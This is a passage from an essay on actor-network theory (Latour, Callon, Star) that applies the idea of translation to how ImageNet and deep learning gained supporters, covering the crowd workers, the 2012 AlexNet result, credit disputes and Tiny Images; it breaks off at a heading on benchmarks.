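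All these methods take people's interests as they are. Latour's fourth kind of translation changes those interests, and he lists five tactics for this. One is to reinterpret a goal people already have. In Latour's telling, American generals turned down the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal for an atomic bomb, saying that a new weapon always takes a generation to develop. Szilard asked how they would win the war if Germany got the bomb first. They still wanted to win the war, but now they needed physicists to do it.

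A builder can also give people a goal they never had. George Eastman found that only a few well-equipped amateurs would buy his photographic plates, so he set out to make everyone from 6 to 96 want to take pictures. This also required inventing a new group, the amateur photographer of any age. Latour's better example of a new grouping comes from public health. In the mid-nineteenth century, rich and poor each suspected that officials who wanted to clean up cities were making rules that favoured the other. Pasteur and his allies instead divided people into the sick, healthy carriers, the immune and the vaccinated. A rich man's son could die of typhoid carried by a poor maid, so both classes now had a reason to support the officials.

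Another tactic is to make the detour so gradual that nobody notices it. In 1871, after Prussia defeated France, a columnist argued that the German soldiers had won because they were healthier, that they were healthier because German science was better, and that German science was better because it had more money. The French Assembly was then cutting its science budget, so the columnist concluded that a reader who wanted revenge should write to his representative. Latour admires how smoothly these steps fit together but doesn't ask whether any of them was true. Whether they are true affects how long an alliance lasts. The hygienists' new groups held together partly because typhoid did spread from maids to their employers' children, as it had before anyone grouped people that way.

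The last tactic is to win the credit for what everyone has built, which Latour treats as a separate problem.

When these methods succeed, the builder becomes indispensable, which is Latour's fifth translation. The builder then controls an obligatory passage point, meaning a fact, tool or place that others must go through to reach their own goals. The Bell telephone company achieved this in the United States. Early telephone lines garbled voices after a few kilometres, and the mechanical repeaters that boosted the signal were expensive and unreliable. The physicist Robert Millikan, who had taught Bell director Jewett, lent him some of his best students. One of them, Arnold, modified another inventor's vacuum tube so that it greatly amplified weak signals. Bell installed the new repeaters at six places along 5,500 kilometres of cable, and in 1914 its line reached from coast to coast. Smaller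 companies had no laboratories and could not compete, so anyone who wanted to telephone across the continent had to go through Bell.

### Recruiting allies and getting the credit

Recruiting allies and taking credit for the result call for opposite behaviour. A builder compromises with as many people as possible to gain allies, but wants a short list of contributors when credit is assigned.

The English surgeon Joseph Lister read Pasteur's work on fermentation and thought that infected wounds might be similar. After years of trials, he made killing germs a routine part of surgery. Lister generously credited Pasteur with the idea, though Pasteur had never turned it into a method surgeons could use. Other surgeons had suspected the same connection earlier, and many colleagues had helped. Historians can argue that any of these people deserves the credit, but Latour thinks such arguments should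 be kept separate from the question of how antiseptic surgery came about. He compares this to the battle of Borodino, where half a million people fought, fled, and ignored or confused their orders, yet everyone later said that Napoleon had won.

Pasteur was good at winning the support of farmers, officials and engineers by going along with them, and at then persuading people that they had all been applying his ideas. Diesel was worse at the second, although the engine is still named after him.

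The distinction lets a historian describe what each person did without first deciding who deserves the credit. Latour goes too far when he adds that everyone in a collective effort is equally necessary. MAN could have found another match factory for its prototype much more easily than another team of engineers who understood the engine.

### Why people stay only if things cooperate

Latour thinks that arguments alone will not keep people in a project they have joined, and that the materials must also behave predictably. Diesel had expected any fuel to ignite at very high pressure, which would have made his engine versatile enough to interest almost everyone. MAN's machine tools could produce the pressure, but only kerosene ignited, and not reliably. Kerosene needed exactly the right mixture of fuel and air, so Diesel forced both into the cylinder with powerful pumps. The engine then ran,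 but it was large and expensive, so he had to give up the market for small engines.

Pasteur had a similar problem with farmers whose animals were dying of anthrax. They were very interested in a vaccine that any vet could rely on, but not in watching a bacillus under a microscope. Latour reports that the vaccine depended on the temperature of the culture. A few days at 44°C weakened the bacillus enough to make a vaccine, but at 45°C it died, and at 41°C it formed spores and was useless. A mistake of a few degrees in a Paris laboratory could therefore have lost Pasteur the support of farmers all over France.

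Latour defines a machine as an arrangement in which unreliable parts control one another, which is the surest way to keep them together. In the early Newcomen steam engine, a worker had to open and close a valve at every stroke, until somebody, supposedly a lazy boy, connected the valve to the piston so that the piston's movement worked it. Latour then defines a black box more narrowly, as many elements made to act as one. Semi-professional photographers coated and developed their own materials, so they had to handle the elements separately for each picture. Kodak's customers held a single object that they couldn't open without spoiling the film.

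Latour suggests drawing two maps of any such object, one of the people whose support it needs and one of the things that hold it together. A change in one map should show up in the other. The inventor of Post-it notes at 3M had a glue that barely stuck and a marketing department that saw no use for it. He could change the glue or change the department's mind. He kept the glue, handed out samples to the company's secretaries, and told them to ask marketing when they wanted more.

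### The scallops of Saint-Brieuc Bay

Latour's colleague Callon applied the idea of translation to a project that went wrong. *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows three French marine biologists who had seen scallop farming in Japan. Growers there hung collectors in the sea, and scallop larvae attached to them and grew out of reach of predators. The growers later scattered the young scallops on the seabed to mature. At a 1972 conference in Brest, the biologists discussed trying this in Saint-Brieuc Bay in Brittany, where the catch was falling. But the scallops there were a different species, and it wasn't clear that their larvae would attach to a collector.

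Callon divides the story into four "moments", which can overlap. In the first, problematisation, the biologists defined what everyone else wanted in a way that made their own research indispensable. In their account, the fishermen wanted to protect their future income, other scientists wanted to know more about the species, and the scallops had to reproduce to survive. The biologists argued that all of them depended on an answer to the same question, how the larvae attach themselves, which made that question the obligatory passage point.

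Interessement means putting something between potential allies and whatever might draw them away. For the larvae, this was a fine net bag that kept out starfish and sheltered them from currents and dredges. For the fishermen's representatives, it was meetings and graphs of the shrinking stock, and for the other scientists, it was talks and papers.

Callon uses "enrolment" to mean the bargaining through which each party comes to accept its role. Most of the work went into getting the larvae to attach to the collectors. The biologists learned that larvae attached best in the inner bay, where the tides were weakest, and within five metres of the seabed. Young scallops grew more slowly on collectors made of straw or broom, because water didn't flow through them properly. The other scientists accepted the results on condition that the biologists acknowledged earlier work on the species, and the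 fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

In mobilisation, the last moment, a few represent many. About a hundred larvae had attached themselves, and a handful of delegates had spoken for the fishermen. Callon compares counting the larvae to counting votes. In November 1974, in a lecture theatre in Brest, the biologists used tables and curves to speak for all the scallops and fishermen of the bay.

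The alliance broke down in the following years. The collectors stayed empty, and the biologists blamed water temperature, currents, predators and disease. The scallops from the one good season were maturing in a protected part of the bay. One Christmas Eve, when prices were high, a crowd of fishermen dredged them up, although their delegates had supported the long-term plan. The biologists' director and funders began to have doubts.

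Callon describes both events as betrayals. He had committed to using the same vocabulary for nature and society, a rule he calls generalised symmetry, and he explains in a note that he isn't attributing motives to scallops. The shared vocabulary makes it easier to see that the biologists twice made the mistake of trusting a small, unrepresentative sample, but it obscures how different the remedies were. The biologists could try to change the fishermen's minds, and launched a large campaign to inform them, but with the larvae they could only change the equipment.

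Latour studied another failure in his later book *Aramis, or the Love of Technology*. Aramis was a plan for small driverless cabins in Paris that would travel close together like a train, linked electronically instead of by physical couplings. The cabins would then separate to take passengers to their destinations without changing vehicles. The Paris transport authority and the engineering company Matra worked on it from about 1970 until the project ended in 1987. The participants Latour interviewed disagreed about why it had failed. He concluded that its supporters had kept the original idea almost intact while governments, budgets and proposed routes changed around them. By the time the project ended, Matra's simpler driverless metro in Lille was carrying passengers, and its builders had been more willing to compromise.

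### Why facts seem to spread by themselves

Latour uses the term "diffusion model" for the view that facts and machines spread because of their own qualities, which is easy to believe once many people have accepted them. In this model, a great inventor has an idea, which then travels through society until some group resists it. Many French physicians took little interest in Pasteur's work until 1894. In the diffusion model, they were backward and then saw reason. Latour points out that preventive medicine was taking away their business. They changed their minds when Pasteur's institute produced a serum against diphtheria, which they could use to treat people who were already ill. In the translation model, their change of mind is explained by what had changed in the product.

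The diffusion model also leaves out the many people a simple device needs. Eastman's customers only had to press a button because his company had salesmen, repairers and machines for coating film. If a diesel engine rusts on a dock in a poor country, someone who accepts the diffusion model will blame the local culture, while Latour would look for the missing mechanics and spare parts.

Latour tells observers not to use nature to explain how a controversy ended. His fourth rule of method extends this restriction to society, because settling a controversy changes which groups exist and what they want. The rule suits the amateur photographers, who were not a group before Eastman. It fits the physicians badly, because they wanted to keep their patients long before anyone had a serum, and Latour's own explanation depends on that wish.

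### Cooperation without agreement

People can also work together while wanting different things. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence of how changing environments drive evolution. Annie Alexander, the sugar heiress who paid for the museum, wanted to record California's wildlife before it disappeared. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and cared about conservation, and the university wanted prestige. Backwoods trappers wanted money, and Alexander struggled to stop them from breaking animals' skulls by hitting them on the head.

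Star and Griesemer explain the museum's success partly by what they call boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. One type is an area with a shared outline, such as California, which the collectors mapped by trails and campsites and the biologists by ecological zone. The other types are repositories such as the museum's collection, from which people take what they need; deliberately vague ideas such as that of a species; and standard forms. Grinnell made collectors record the place and time of each capture in a fixed format. They could do this without knowing his theory, and it kept their records comparable. Latour calls this kind of work metrology.

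"Consensus is not necessary for cooperation," Star and Griesemer write. In the accounts of Callon, Latour and Law, one entrepreneur funnels everyone through a single passage point. At the Berkeley museum, they argue, several people were trying to make themselves indispensable at once. The difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because collectors who wanted money or scientific recognition still had to follow Grinnell's rules. Star and Griesemer also admit that they say far more about the director and the sponsor than about the trappers, partly because the university had kept the administrators' papers. Their main addition to Latour is that allies don't always have to be persuaded to adopt a new goal.

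The term "boundary object" became popular, and Star later complained in *This is Not a Boundary Object* about how people used it. Most had kept only the idea that an object can mean different things to different groups. She and Griesemer had also meant it to cover the practical arrangements for information and work, and the movement between a loose shared version of the object and more precise local ones.

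### The people a strategist overlooks

Susan Leigh Star raised a more basic objection to translation in an essay in *A Sociology of Monsters* (Law 1991). She thought Latour's Pasteur resembled a company executive who presents himself differently to farmers, statisticians and health officials, then gets the credit for work done by secretaries, wives and technicians. A researcher who views the network from the executive's position will miss this work.

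Star also wanted to know what a successful network does to people it doesn't suit. She was allergic to onions. At McDonald's she once asked for a hamburger without them and waited 45 minutes while everyone around her got their food right away. After it happened again, she ordered the same as everyone else and scraped the onions off with a plastic knife. McDonald's is a stable network for most customers, but for her it meant trouble and extra work. She placed this small annoyance on the same scale as the exclusion of people in wheelchairs from buildings they can't enter. Latour had written in an article about an automatic door closer that the device did its job well if one disregarded maintenance and the few people it discriminated against, but Star saw no reason to disregard either.

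Latour has some good replies. Star reports one in her essay, that describing people and machines in the same terms does not mean ignoring differences in people's access or experience. In *Science in Action* he concedes that he has told his stories from the point of view of the scientists doing the enlisting, and warns that this may make them look like the centre of everything. His distinction between recruitment and credit even supports Star's argument, because it separates the work many people do from the fame a few receive.

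But Star has found a real weakness in Latour's method. An observer who follows the builder will notice people who leave or interfere, as the fishermen of Saint-Brieuc did. Star didn't leave or interfere. She still bought her hamburger from McDonald's, and nobody there had any reason to know about the plastic knife. A researcher has to start with someone other than the builder to find people like her, or like the online workers who labelled ImageNet's photographs.

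Some of her claims are too strong. She writes that every enrolment destroys the world of those it leaves out, and lists immunology and herbal medicine among the knowledge that Pasteur's success pushed aside. Immunology is a strange example, since his vaccines helped to found it. She does accept, following Donna Haraway, that this destruction is rarely total and that many people join only partly.

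### Whether any outcome would fit

The vocabulary of translation is so flexible that it might fit anything. Latour says that if people pass a claim on unchanged, many allies must be keeping them in line, and that if they block, ignore or alter it, they must have ties to other interests. Callon likewise says that "anything goes" as a method for winning allies, and that the links between scallops and fishermen became visible "only after the event". He describes his own account as "no more, but no less valid, than any other".

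Callon and Latour could answer that they are offering a vocabulary for describing events, and that nobody expects to predict events with it. Some descriptions are still better than others. Callon's readers learn that the biologists relied on about a hundred larvae and a few delegates, which they would not learn from a report that the project failed because of bad luck and greed. This is a reasonable defence of the scallop study but a weaker one of Latour, who also wants to explain why some builders succeed.

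Latour attributes the failure of Aramis to its supporters' refusal to compromise. Compromise may well help, but projects whose supporters do compromise can still fail. The biologists at Saint-Brieuc kept adjusting their collectors, and the larvae stopped attaching anyway. Diesel redesigned his engine many times and still went bankrupt. These cases give no way to tell in advance how much compromise is enough, or which part of a design to give up.

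Some of Latour's claims could be proved wrong, though. He says that a machine can reach many more users only if its builders change it or surround it with more people. Diesel's early licensees fit this claim, because they bought an unfinished engine with only a few mechanics to look after it. A complicated machine that spread quickly among untrained users, without redesign, sellers or repairers, would count against it. An observer in Brest in 1974 could also have written down which allies the biologists had to keep, then watched what happened.

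## How ImageNet and deep learning gained supporters

ImageNet had few allies in 2007. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had just arrived at Princeton University, wanted to build this dataset by collecting photographs of nearly everything English has a noun for, and senior colleagues and funders thought it was a bad idea. Five years later, a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units that adjusts its own connections during training, won by a huge margin in a contest based on ImageNet. Most contestants switched to neural networks within a year, and the method soon became known as deep learning. Li didn't describe these events in Latour's terms, and some of them match none of his translations.

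### Doubts about the project

In 2007, computer vision researchers mostly tried to improve their models and tested them on small datasets. Caltech 101, which Li had helped build, had about 9,000 images. Li thought the field needed far more data. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), a history of ImageNet, recounts that senior colleagues told her the task was too ambitious for a junior professor. Federal funders rejected her proposals, and reviewers commented that the project's only redeeming feature was that she was a woman.

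Fei-Fei Li was offering other researchers a detour in Latour's sense, but their usual route wasn't blocked, since they could still publish improvements on small datasets. The detour also looked very long by Li's own estimate, which Li and Jia Deng (2017) reproduce in *Where have we been?*, the slides of a talk looking back on ImageNet. The original plan was for undergraduates to check the images. The estimate assumed 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, three people checking every image, and a speed of two images a second. At that rate, the work would take one person 600 million seconds, or 19 years without a break.

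Li's team next considered letting programs do part of the labelling, but decided against it because a dataset made by machines could only be as good as the best algorithms of the time. Nobody could have used such a dataset to show that a new algorithm was better.

Latour's idea of a detour explains why sensible people turned Li down, but not the reviewers' comment about her sex, which had nothing to do with what anyone could gain from the project.

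### Nouns, photographs and votes

The list of nouns came from WordNet. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist at Princeton who worked on it, told Li that her team had once tried to find a picture for each word and had given up. Li took over their goal and the name they had planned to use, ImageNet, but she wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures for each noun. This fits the kind of translation Latour considers easiest, offering people something they already want. WordNet was also a black box, in that Li's team could use its 80,000 groups of nouns without asking how the lexicographers had chosen them. As a result, the team also acquired the insulting categories that Crawford and Paglen later exposed.

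The team searched the web for photographs. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) explain in *ImageNet*, the paper that introduced the dataset, that search engines returned at most about a thousand results per query. To get more, the team added broader words, so that "whippet" became "whippet dog", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one result in ten showed the right thing. Some sites tried to block automated downloading, and Li later described using changing internet addresses to get around the blocks.

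None of Latour's translations fits this step. Latour's builders have to win people over because those people can refuse, but someone whose holiday photo was on the web in 2008 had no practical way to refuse. The team needed the photographs but not the cooperation of the people who had taken them or appeared in them, and nobody tried to interest those people in anything. In *Large image datasets*, a critical audit of ImageNet and similar collections, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) put the number of ImageNet's images obtained with consent at zero.

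Checking the photographs did require cooperation, so Li's team paid people to do it through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Between 2007 and 2010, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries judged whether each candidate image showed a given thing. Paying them was again the easiest kind of translation, but it didn't make their answers reliable. Six people shown the same pictures disagreed about which ones showed a Burmese cat.

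The team therefore had at least ten workers judge each image in a starting sample for every category. A program used these votes to calculate how much to trust any combination of answers. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97 per cent confidence that an image showed a cat, but only 83 per cent that it showed a Burmese cat, so the program collected more votes for the breed. This system closely matches Latour's definition of a machine, in which unreliable parts control one another. Other people checked a sample of 80 categories and found that 99.7 per cent of the images were correctly labelled.

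### A poster, then a contest

Li's team presented ImageNet at a computer vision conference in Miami Beach in 2009. The dataset then had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and the team promised in its paper to reach about 50 million images within two years. The team had a poster in a corner of the conference centre and gave out pens and key rings. Few people took up the dataset, although it was large, carefully checked and free. Latour considered this kind of neglect worse than an attack.

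To encourage people to use ImageNet, its team started a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. It first ran in 2010, alongside PASCAL VOC, which had set the standard for such contests since 2005. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, their own history of the contest, the organisers (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) say that many of their design choices came from PASCAL VOC. Contestants in both downloaded labelled training images, ran their programs on test images whose labels the organisers kept back, and discussed the results at a workshop. The new contest was much larger, with 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images in 2010, compared with PASCAL VOC's 20 categories and 19,737 images.

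Li's team again followed other people's interests by giving vision researchers a yearly contest, a format they already liked. The team also had to change what it offered. The contest used 1,000 categories from a project meant to cover most English nouns, and the organisers kept adjusting them. They dropped "New Zealand beach" because nobody could say exactly where in a picture the beach was, and in 2012 they replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog. Latour had warned that allies change whatever they take up, and ImageNet's users did so too. Most ignored WordNet's hierarchy, which the 2009 paper had presented as one of ImageNet's main attractions. Li and Deng list this among the project's unexpected outcomes, and note that most work still used about a million of its 15 million images.

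The contest didn't attract many people at first either. The table uses figures from Russakovsky and colleagues. A program could name up to five categories for each image, and the organisers counted an error if none was correct.

| Year | Teams | Winner | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | NEC and two US universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 4 | Xerox and an Argentine research centre | 25.8% |
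| 2012 | 6 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 24 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 36 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |

Although the organisers had borrowed a successful format and the dataset was free, fewer teams entered in 2012 than in the first year. Other researchers may have used ImageNet without entering, so the number of teams may understate its use. Still, someone who knew only these first three rows would not have expected ImageNet to become the field's standard.

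### The result in October 2012

The winners in 2010 and 2011 had used the usual approach, in which researchers design ways of describing an image, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch, and a statistical method learns which descriptions go with which category. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network, later called AlexNet. Such a network slides small pattern detectors across the image, and each layer combines the patterns the previous layer found. Early layers might respond to the pointed edge of a cat's ear and later ones to the whole cat. The network learns these detectors from the labelled images, so researchers don't have to design them.

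AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers. A network that large can easily memorise its training images and then fail on new ones. The Toronto team reduced this risk with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. They also trained the network on graphics chips, which made training fast enough to be practical.

The Toronto team's error rate was 16.4 per cent, against 26.2 for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using the older approach. The 15.3 per cent often quoted for AlexNet comes from entries that the Toronto team had also trained on extra ImageNet pictures. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, three leading neural network researchers, later wrote that the method had "almost halve[d]" the error rate. The reduction was 37 per cent without the extra pictures and 42 per cent with them, so the result came to look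 slightly more impressive in later papers.

Nobody planned for ImageNet to make neural networks successful, and Li and Deng list that success under "unexpected outcomes". Hinton had championed neural networks for decades while they were unfashionable, and the contest let his team show what the networks could do. Latour's builders usually know whom they want to recruit and work out what to offer them. Li's team held an open contest, and Hinton, who became its most important ally, joined for his own purposes.

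AlexNet and ImageNet each gave the other support it could hardly have got elsewhere at the time. A network of AlexNet's size would probably have memorised much of the training data in PASCAL VOC, which had only 20,000 or so images. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images made such a large network worth building, and its hidden test labels made the result hard to dismiss. That result was in turn the most convincing argument yet for Li's view that the field needed more data. The number of teams in the ImageNet competition rose from 6 to 24 the following year. Even without the six that entered only a new event, in which programs had to find every object in a picture, the number tripled.

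Part of this growth may have come from the end of PASCAL VOC, which held its last contest in 2012, the year its leader, Mark Everingham, died. Teams that wanted a yearly contest in object recognition then had one fewer to choose from. The figures can't show how many teams came because of AlexNet and how many came because PASCAL VOC had ended.

### The researchers who switched

Many vision researchers had good reasons to stay away from neural networks. One recalled in CVPR Daily, a magazine published at the field's main conference, hearing as a doctoral student that neural networks didn't work and should be left alone. The researcher followed this advice and so knew very little about them in 2012, when the result felt like "a major tsunami". People with a classical training "were the dinosaurs", the researcher said, and Yann LeCun and others were saying that the wave would sweep them away.

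Some reviewers also objected to neural networks on principle. According to the Toronto team, a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers wanted to understand recognition as well as achieve it, and a network that learned its own detectors did not seem to help them understand it.

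The resistance ended quickly. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. Nine of the 18 teams in that year's basic classification task had lower error rates than Toronto's 16.4 per cent. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford were on the team that came third in 2012 using the older approach, with an error rate of 27 per cent. In 2014 their group's network, VGG, reached 7.3 per cent, just behind the winner. Some teams switched only partly. The University of Amsterdam's winning entry in the 2013 event for finding every object used hand-designed descriptions of colour, then adjusted the scores with a convolutional network.

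Latour's idea of a detour fits this episode better than it fits any earlier one. The usual route looked blocked, because the best 2012 entry using the older approach did slightly worse than the best entry in 2011, though the new dog breeds may have made the test harder. The detour was also short, because a researcher with a few thousand pictures of something else could reuse what a network had already learned from ImageNet's million. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University improved on AlexNet's design and then applied a network trained on ImageNet to other datasets, retraining only its last layer.

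Zeiler and Fergus also responded to people who wanted insight. They traced the activity of a network's units back to the image to show which patterns each responded to, and covered parts of a picture to find out which ones the network relied on. Clarifai, the 2013 winner, used this technique to choose its designs. The critics had wanted to know how to design a vision system by hand. They got a way of studying systems that nobody had designed by hand instead, and many seem to have accepted the exchange. Latour would call this changing people's interests, his fourth kind of translation.

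Companies also began to support deep learning. According to HITB's *Google's AI Wizard Unveils a New Twist on Neural Networks*, Google was employing all three members of the Toronto team within six months. Denton and colleagues, who use Latour's terms, point out that deep learning then increased the demand for computing power, specialised hardware and still larger datasets, which only big technology companies and major universities could obtain. They suggest comparing its spread to what the sociologist Joan Fujimura called a bandwagon in cancer research, where scientists took up molecular biology partly because so many others were doing so. Some of this probably happened in computer vision too. But a team that halved its error rate by switching had a reason to switch whatever other teams did, though that reason may not explain the whole change.

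### Two camps in the citation record

*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a social history of AI, places these events in a much longer dispute between symbolic and connectionist researchers. Symbolic researchers write down facts and rules for a machine to reason with, while connectionists work on neural networks. The symbolic researchers mocked and excluded the connectionists for decades. In the paper's account, the connectionists returned by using huge amounts of data and computing power, and revived the cybernetic idea of a machine that adapts to its surroundings.

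They searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for terms typical of each side. Terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning" returned 106,278 connectionist publications, and terms such as "expert system" and "theorem prover" returned 65,522 symbolic ones. They plotted the ratio between the two sides' cited publications over time. For a second figure, they took 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and linked the 100 most cited authors by how often others cited them together. A program that looks for groups in networks divided these authors into two.

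The maps are good evidence that AI had two bodies of literature whose readers seldom overlapped. They are less useful for explaining Toronto's win in 2012, because the teams it beat weren't doing symbolic AI. Most used a statistical method called a support vector machine, which also learns from examples. Neither list of search terms includes that method, so the researchers who called themselves dinosaurs would mostly be missing from the maps. Citation counts also don't distinguish papers that build on earlier work from papers that attack it.

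Cardon and colleagues say it isn't obvious that deep learning descends from the field called artificial intelligence, since much of that field had rejected it. After deep learning succeeded at recognising images and translating languages, it took over the term "artificial intelligence". This resembles Latour's tactic of reinterpreting a goal people already have. Researchers still wanted an intelligent machine, but they now looked for intelligence in accurate predictions and much less in explicit reasoning.

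### The people who checked the images

Most versions of this story barely mention the 49,000 workers. A recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), says ImageNet's makers built it "by crowdsourcing annotations", and then lists the winning systems by name and year. Li and Deng credit the workers more than most. Their closing slide names 34 contributors, friends and advisers, and adds a line for "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers".

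In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, a critical history of ImageNet, Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole (2021) argue that such omissions reflect a way of thinking. They found three recurring themes in influential texts about the dataset: that more data is better, that computation can settle what images mean, and that some kinds of work on data can stay hidden. Their method, genealogy, traces how a practice came to seem natural. It is suited to studying how people have told ImageNet's story, but texts that leave out the workers can't show much about what the workers thought of the job. Prabhu and Birhane say that labelling through platforms like Mechanical Turk often exploits underpaid workers, though they make this point about the platforms in general.

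Leaving the workers out also distorts the technical history. The organisers checked 1,500 of the contest's test images and found five wrong labels, an error rate of 0.3 per cent. Northcutt and colleagues later audited 50,000 images and found an error rate of at least 6 per cent. One likely reason for the gap is the question the workers had to answer. They saw a definition and a set of pictures, and said whether each picture contained the thing defined. A worker shown a photograph of a dog on a sofa could correctly say yes to either "dog" or "sofa", but the contest allowed only one correct label per image. Prabhu and Birhane report this criticism from other researchers. Some of the labelling errors that later audits counted were accurate answers to a question that the designers had made too narrow.

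Star's objection to Latour applies here with some force, because an account that follows Li from one success to the next mentions the workers only once, as a solution to her problem. They are also easy to forget because she needed them only as a group. Any one of them could have stopped without her noticing, but with none of them ImageNet would have been a collection of search results, nine tenths of them wrong.

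### Who gets the credit

The story of deep learning shows why Latour treated credit separately from recruitment. The 2012 network is named after Krizhevsky. The article about Google's "AI wizard" says that anyone looking for someone to blame for the excitement about AI should start with Hinton, and mentions that he had two graduate students with him. Li and Deng's slides quote a remark that datasets, not algorithms, might be what limits progress towards human-level AI, which shifts credit towards people who build datasets. Even ImageNet's name came from an abandoned project of Fellbaum's colleagues.

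The sharpest dispute is over who invented deep learning. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published a review of the field in *Nature* in 2015 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who ran a neural network laboratory in Switzerland, complained that the three cited one another generously in the review and neglected earlier inventors. He pointed to Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained networks with many layers in Soviet Ukraine in the 1960s, and Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed a forerunner of the convolutional network in Japan around 1980. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, a team from Schmidhuber's laboratory won a contest in recognising German traffic signs by running convolutional networks on graphics chips, and made fewer mistakes than people did.

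Historians can settle parts of this dispute by reading dated papers. Fukushima's design came first, regardless of how many people cite someone else for it. Dates can't settle who is responsible for deep learning as a whole, because that depends on how much an early idea should count against a later demonstration. The traffic sign contest also helps to show what ImageNet contributed. A very similar method had beaten its rivals publicly in that contest, but most vision researchers carried on as before. Traffic signs are flat, standardised and designed to be easy to recognise, so a sceptic could reasonably doubt that the method would work on photographs of whippets and sofas. There was much less room for that doubt after the method won on ImageNet's thousand categories of ordinary things.

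### A larger dataset that did not become the standard

An explanation of ImageNet's success should also explain why a similar dataset, such as 80 Million Tiny Images, didn't do as well. A group at MIT published Tiny Images in 2008, a year before ImageNet appeared. Like ImageNet's makers, the group took nouns from WordNet, entered them into search engines and made the results available to everyone. Tiny Images was also 25 times the size of ImageNet's first version. If researchers had simply wanted the most data or the earliest dataset, they would have chosen Tiny Images.

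Nobody had checked Tiny Images by hand, and Deng and colleagues estimated that 10 to 25 per cent of the pictures in a typical category were correct. The pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, compared with about 400 by 350 in ImageNet. Unlike ImageNet, Tiny Images also had no yearly contest.

Deng and colleagues tested the first two differences themselves. They imitated Tiny Images by shrinking their own unchecked search results to 32 by 32 pixels. A program then identified animals by finding the 100 most similar pictures and counting their labels as votes. It did better when they replaced the unchecked pictures with checked ones. It did much better again with full-size pictures, but they also switched to a more sophisticated method for that comparison, so the improvement wasn't due to picture size alone. They were also testing their own imitation of a dataset they wanted to replace. The MIT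 group hadn't been trying to build a benchmark. It had set out to show that simple methods work reasonably well with enough pictures, even badly labelled ones.

Part of Tiny Images did become a standard. In 2009 Krizhevsky, Hinton and a colleague published CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 of the tiny pictures that they had paid students to sort into ten categories. It became one of the most widely used benchmarks in machine learning, even though its pictures were just as small and it had no yearly contest. This suggests that checked labels mattered more than the contest or the size of the pictures, since a program's score means very little if most of the labels it is scored against are wrong. Explaining ImageNet's rise only by Li's skill in attracting contestants would leave out the role of the labels, and the same explanation would be hard to apply to CIFAR-10.

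But checked labels weren't enough either. PASCAL VOC had them and a loyal group of contestants, but it never had enough images to train a network like AlexNet. ImageNet had both checked labels and a very large number of images, and then a team that needed both came along. Two or three datasets are too few to say how much the labels, the size and the team each contributed.

In 2020, Prabhu and Birhane reported that Tiny Images, which had not been checked, used racist and misogynistic slurs as labels. ImageNet's maintainers had removed categories when they faced the same problem, but the MIT group withdrew its whole dataset. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes the group's explanation that there were too many images to inspect and that people often couldn't recognise what such small ones showed. By then the dataset had been available for 12 years, so the slurs can't explain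 why researchers had preferred ImageNet. Researchers continued to use CIFAR-10, whose pictures all came from Tiny Images.

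## How benchmarks became measures that research must pass through

ImageNet's organisers could put teams from Toronto, Tokyo and Amsterdam in one table because they scored every entry against the same hidden labels. In the last chapter of *Science in Action*, Latour argues that scientists owe much of their power over distant things to arrangements like this, which gather results from many places in a comparable form.

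### Records that travel

In July 1787 the French navigator Lapérouse landed on Sakhalin, off the east coast of Asia, and wanted to know whether it was an island, which the people living there already knew. In Latour's telling, an old man drew a map in the sand, and a younger man, who saw that the tide was about to wash it away, drew it again in Lapérouse's notebook. The islanders could always draw another map, but Lapérouse would be gone within days and had orders to bring geographical information back to Versailles, so he needed the copy on paper. His ships later sank in the Pacific, but a member of the expedition had carried the notes home across Siberia, so the next French captain could know the coast before he saw it.

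Latour calls a record like the notebook map an immutable mobile. People can carry it elsewhere without it changing, and can combine it with other records of the same kind. A centre of calculation is a place where people gather such records and work on them together. In his astronomical example, Tycho Brahe had his own observations and the printed tables of earlier astronomers in front of him at the same time, which made the disagreements between them easy to see. Latour thinks Brahe's advantage came from having these records together, and that we needn't suppose he had an unusual mind.

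Records can also go back out, but only to places that someone has prepared for them. A person who wants to know the time looks at a watch, which somebody set by a better clock, which somebody else checked against a reference clock. Anyone who loses contact with this chain soon becomes unsure of the time. Latour calls the upkeep of such chains metrology, a term he uses for all the work of keeping measures the same everywhere so that facts hold outside the laboratory. He cites an estimate from the US National Bureau of Standards that the country spent 6 per cent of its national product on keeping its physical measures stable, three times what it spent on research and development. The exact figure must depend on what the bureau counted, but it supports his point that it costs money every year to keep facts valid everywhere.

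### How far a score is such a record

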